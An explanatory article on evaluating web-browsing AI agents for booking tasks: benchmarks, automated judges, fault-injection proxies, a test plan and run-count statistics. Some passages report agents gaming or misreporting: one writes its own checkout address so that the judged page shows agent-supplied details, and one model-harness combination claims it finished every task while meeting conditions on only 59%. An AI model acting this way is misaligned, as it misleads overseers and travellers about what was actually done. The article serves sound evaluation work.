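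Two examples come closer to an actual booking. In the first, Awadallah and colleagues' agent searched Orbitz and stopped after 16 actions when it found the Legoland Hotel in California sold out. The run received full marks for both its method and its result, but the agent never reached a summary page. It could have given the same report if the calendar had been on the wrong month and the hotel had been full then too.

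The consultancy Bain tried to book with several large European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies, using three kinds of tool: the agencies' own plugins, browser agents, and airline links that a chatbot generated. Bain counted an attempt as successful if it reached the payment page, which no tool did reliably. Browser agents regularly got stuck on date pickers or fare selectors, looped for 10 to 20 minutes and then sent the user to an agency or a price-comparison site. CAPTCHAs, login checks and expired sessions also stopped them.

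Bain's finding covers only visible failures, so an agent that reaches the payment page with a flight on 3 May instead of 5 March would count as a success. The brief also doesn't name the models, so it is unclear how well the result applies to the newest agents.

### Automated judges

The score depends on what evidence the judge is given. When GPT-4o judged the same Claude runs in BookingArena, it passed 12.6% from the last screenshot alone, 16.8% when it also had the page's address, and 21.8% when it had the agent's list of actions too. Logeswaran and colleagues found that the list made the judge too lenient. If the agent had typed "New York", for example, the judge often treated the text as having reached the field. Verdicts based on the list also agreed less well with people's verdicts, so the published scores use only the screenshot and the address.

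The address is weaker evidence if the agent wrote it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a task on an imitation travel site in which the agent had to select a Deluxe Suite at the Paris hotel Le Meurice and stop before entering personal details. The agent read the site's code and composed a checkout address containing the hotel, room, dates, guests and price, instead of using the booking controls. The resulting page looked right, but a judge that saw only that page would have been reading details, including the price, that the agent had supplied.

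Model judges also disagree with people. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked people and models which of two agents had done better on 25 web tasks. GPT-4o agreed with the original human verdict 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. The majority verdict of a new group of people matched the original on 63.2% of tasks, and most of the mismatches were over ties. A booking is easier to judge than a preference because the date is either right or wrong.

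In *ClawBench*, the judge and a human reviewer agreed on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's, so they disagreed on 10 and 23 of the 153 tasks, respectively. A judge with that error rate is accurate enough to distinguish a model that completes a third of the tasks from one that completes a fifteenth, but not to confirm that an agent books the wrong day less than 1% of the time.

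Test sites can score an agent without a judge by logging its choices. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six imitation sites in Russian, including hotel search and rail tickets, that record each choice as the site registers it. The test compares this record with a list of required choices. In one rail task, an agent that picks the wrong fare meets six of seven conditions but scores zero. The test separately records whether the agent said it had finished. One of the 24 combinations of model and harness reported finishing all 152 tasks but had met the conditions on only 59% of them.

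Even checking a log can miss a late mistake, because most of the conditions pass if any entry matches. The exceptions are guest counts and other quantities, where only the last entry counts. An agent that chose 5 March and then accidentally changed it to 6 March might still pass the date condition, unless a later entry also contained the date. The final booking in the database shows which date the agent booked.

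### Unstable connections and changed pages

Most test sites load quickly and never fail. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) measures what happens to agents when sites are slow or fail. It places a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the site. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error or add something to it, without changes to the agent or the site.

They ran agents based on GPT-4o on three existing sets of tasks and introduced three kinds of fault. In the first, the page took ten seconds and then showed a network error. In the second, the server returned an error. In the third, the page's scripts arrived ten seconds late. For the first two, they also tried telling the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error. This table gives the share of tasks completed:

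| Tasks | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

The agents mostly gave up after a network error. On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about 3 because the agent declared the task impossible. Telling the agents to refresh the page almost solved the problem on WebVoyager, whose tasks run on live sites, but helped much less on the other two benchmarks. The tests used GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may recover better without being told to refresh.

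Late scripts hardly changed the results on WebVoyager but worsened them more on the imitation sites, which have fewer scripts. On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times, while a smaller model that received no screenshots reloaded them 15 times. The smaller model also had trouble noticing that buttons were missing or broken. An agent that reads only text could have similar trouble noticing that a price hasn't loaded.

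There is less evidence on how agents handle changed sites. The proxy can rewrite pages, but Kara and colleagues tested only late scripts and pop-ups, not new layouts. Agents usually closed ordinary pop-ups correctly. When a pop-up offered a fake prize behind a large green button, three models pressed the button in 87% to 98% of 112 tasks. This pop-up was a deliberate trap, but a hotel's offer of insurance or membership may look similar, and an agent that accepts the offer to clear the screen changes the booking.

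The refresh instruction would be dangerous on a payment page, because it also applies to timeouts and could lead the agent to book twice. The scores in WAREX don't count duplicate bookings, so an agent could look more reliable with this instruction while still making them. The same kind of proxy could test for this by passing the booking request to the site and discarding the confirmation. The agent would pass if the database contained exactly one booking at the end.

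### A test plan

To test for wrong dates, stale pages and wrong totals, a developer needs a small booking site whose database they can read. Before each run, the test program resets the database and gives the agent a request in ordinary words. After the run, the test program compares the stored booking with the request, and then the agent's report with the stored booking.

| Test | What happens | Correct result |
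|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous date | The agent books a one-way flight for 5 March through a field that puts the month first | One booking for 5 March |
| Locale and time zone | The same request runs in British and American browsers, set to Los Angeles, Lisbon and Tokyo time | The same stored date every time |
| Delayed price | The room rate arrives after 0, 2 or 10 seconds, or never | €624 stored and reported, or no booking if the rate never arrives |
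| Redraw | Two rooms swap places between the snapshot and the click | The room the agent chose, or a stop |
| Expired hold | The server releases the room after one minute and the page stays the same | No other room or higher price without approval |
| Missing line item | The cleaning fee appears only on the last page | €624 stored and reported, or a stop |

Each test also needs a harmless version in which the agent should go ahead. Otherwise, an agent that never books anything would make no mistakes and pass most of the tests. In the harmless version of the redraw test, for example, the photographs could change while the rooms stay in place.

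**Dates.** Four departure dates would cover the main errors: 5, 12 and 25 March, and 1 April. If the agent swaps the day and month, a weekday check catches the error for 5 March but misses it for 12 March. The day and month can't be swapped for 25 March, so that date serves as a comparison. Lisbon is on summer time on 1 April, so that date exposes some time-zone faults that the March dates don't.

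The test should offer each of the two dates through a native field, a text field with the day first, a text field with the month first and a clickable calendar. With two browser languages and three time zones, that makes 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96 runs. Emelyanov and colleagues similarly replace one control and keep the request and the scoring identical, so a difference in results points to the control. Their hotel and rail sites have six kinds of date control between them, but they haven't published separate scores for each, so their results don't yet show which kind causes the most errors.

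Fixed dates in test tasks eventually pass, and the usual ways of updating them can weaken the test. *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that over 75 tasks in the original WebVoyager had fixed dates, and instead calculates dates from the current day, for example 20 days ahead. Emelyanov and colleagues move all the dates in a task forward by the same number of days. Either method can replace 5 March, which an agent could confuse with 3 May, with a date like 25 March, whose day and month can't be swapped. The test program should choose a new date that can still be swapped and is about as many months ahead as the original was, so that the task stays equally hard.

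**Timing.** The test should redraw the page after the agent takes its snapshot, rather than at a set time. The pages in DynWeb changed on a fixed schedule, so a faster model might act before the change. A test harness can hold back the model's answer until the site has swapped the rooms, then carry out the click. Every agent will then face the same change, however fast its model is.

In one run from *WebForge* (2026), a set of tasks on imitation sites, a wrong date led to a wrong price. An agent had to book a venue for 80 guests on 16 May 2026. Its first attempt produced the date 0516-02-02, in the year 516, and the site showed the venue rental as $0. The agent needed eight attempts over 12 steps before it found that the site registered the date only after a click on another field. The rental was then $3,200 and the total $11,440. With the rental at $0, the catering and service fee would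 have come to $7,920. This is the closest published case to a missing price in an agent's booking, although the site produced the zero and the agent corrected the date before paying.

**Approvals.** A test needs a way to answer an agent that asks for permission. In their tests on live sites, Awadallah and colleagues sent a fixed reply telling the agent to continue without inventing information or taking an irreversible step. For a booking test, the simulated traveller should compare the agent's message with the request and approve only if they match, because a traveller who always says yes would also approve a flight on the wrong date.

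To find the cause of a wrong date, the test program should save the date at every stage: in the model's instruction, in the box, in the page's stored value, in the request to the server and in the database. The first wrong value shows where to look. In *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) did something similar with an older agent running on GPT-4o and found a problem that the overall score alone would not have revealed. The right element was among the agent's candidates for 74.4% of actions, and the agent planned to use it for 70.2%. It turned the plan into the correct instruction for 62.9%, but carried out the right action for only 48.8%, because it took the first usable instruction among those from several sections of the page. Letting a model choose among them raised the final figure to 54.3%.

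For the Lisbon hotel, the results could fall into these groups:

| Stored booking | Agent's report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 March, €624 | Booked for €624 | Correct |
| 5–8 March, €624 | Booked for €180 | Wrong total |
| 5–8 February, €624 | Booked for 5–8 March | Wrong date |
| Two bookings, €1,248 | Booked for €624 | Duplicate |
| 5–8 March, €624 | The booking failed | False failure, which may lead to a duplicate |
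| None | Stopped because the price was missing | Safe stop |

A single success rate doesn't distinguish wrong bookings from runs where the agent stopped safely. Suppose one agent makes 80 correct bookings out of 100 and stops safely in the other 20 runs, while another makes 85 correct bookings and 15 wrong ones. The second has the higher success rate, but most travellers would be better off with the first.

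After these tests, the developer can try live sites and block the final request, as *ClawBench* does. In a trial with people doing all 153 tasks, its software blocked every final request and never blocked ordinary navigation. The developer can then check the dates and price that the agent would have sent, but not what the server would have stored. Some problems on live sites also aren't the agent's fault. Of Han's 100 practice tasks for WebFovea, 16 involved sites that Han's network couldn't reach.

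### How many runs are enough

Small error rates add up over a form. If an agent fills in twelve fields, gets each one right 99% of the time and makes its errors independently, the share of fully correct forms is

0.99<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.89.

About one form in nine would contain a mistake. To complete 99% of forms without a mistake, the agent would need to get each field right about 99.92% of the time.

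Operator's results suggest that errors may not be independent. Up to 99% of forms could be correct if the agent's mistakes all fell on the same few forms, compared with 88% if no form had more than one mistake. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case.

A run of successes also proves less than it may seem to. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

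| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 100 runs raises the limit from 3.0% to about 4.7%. These figures also assume that the test runs resemble the bookings the agent will make. A hundred successes in a British browser are almost no evidence that the agent will succeed in an American one. The 96 date runs described above would uncover faults that appear every time in a particular combination of settings, but they are harder than ordinary bookings, so their failure rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in everyday use.

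Princeton University has paused adding new models to its leaderboard of web agents to focus on measuring reliability, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page. Cheaper models may make large numbers of runs affordable. Emelyanov and colleagues paid $17.88 for 152 tasks in one configuration with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each task took an average of 221 seconds. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $350 and take 184 hours, or less than a day with ten agents working in parallel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per task in *ClawBench*, so 3,000 runs would cost about $22,500. The developer would need to repeat the runs after any change to the model or the harness.
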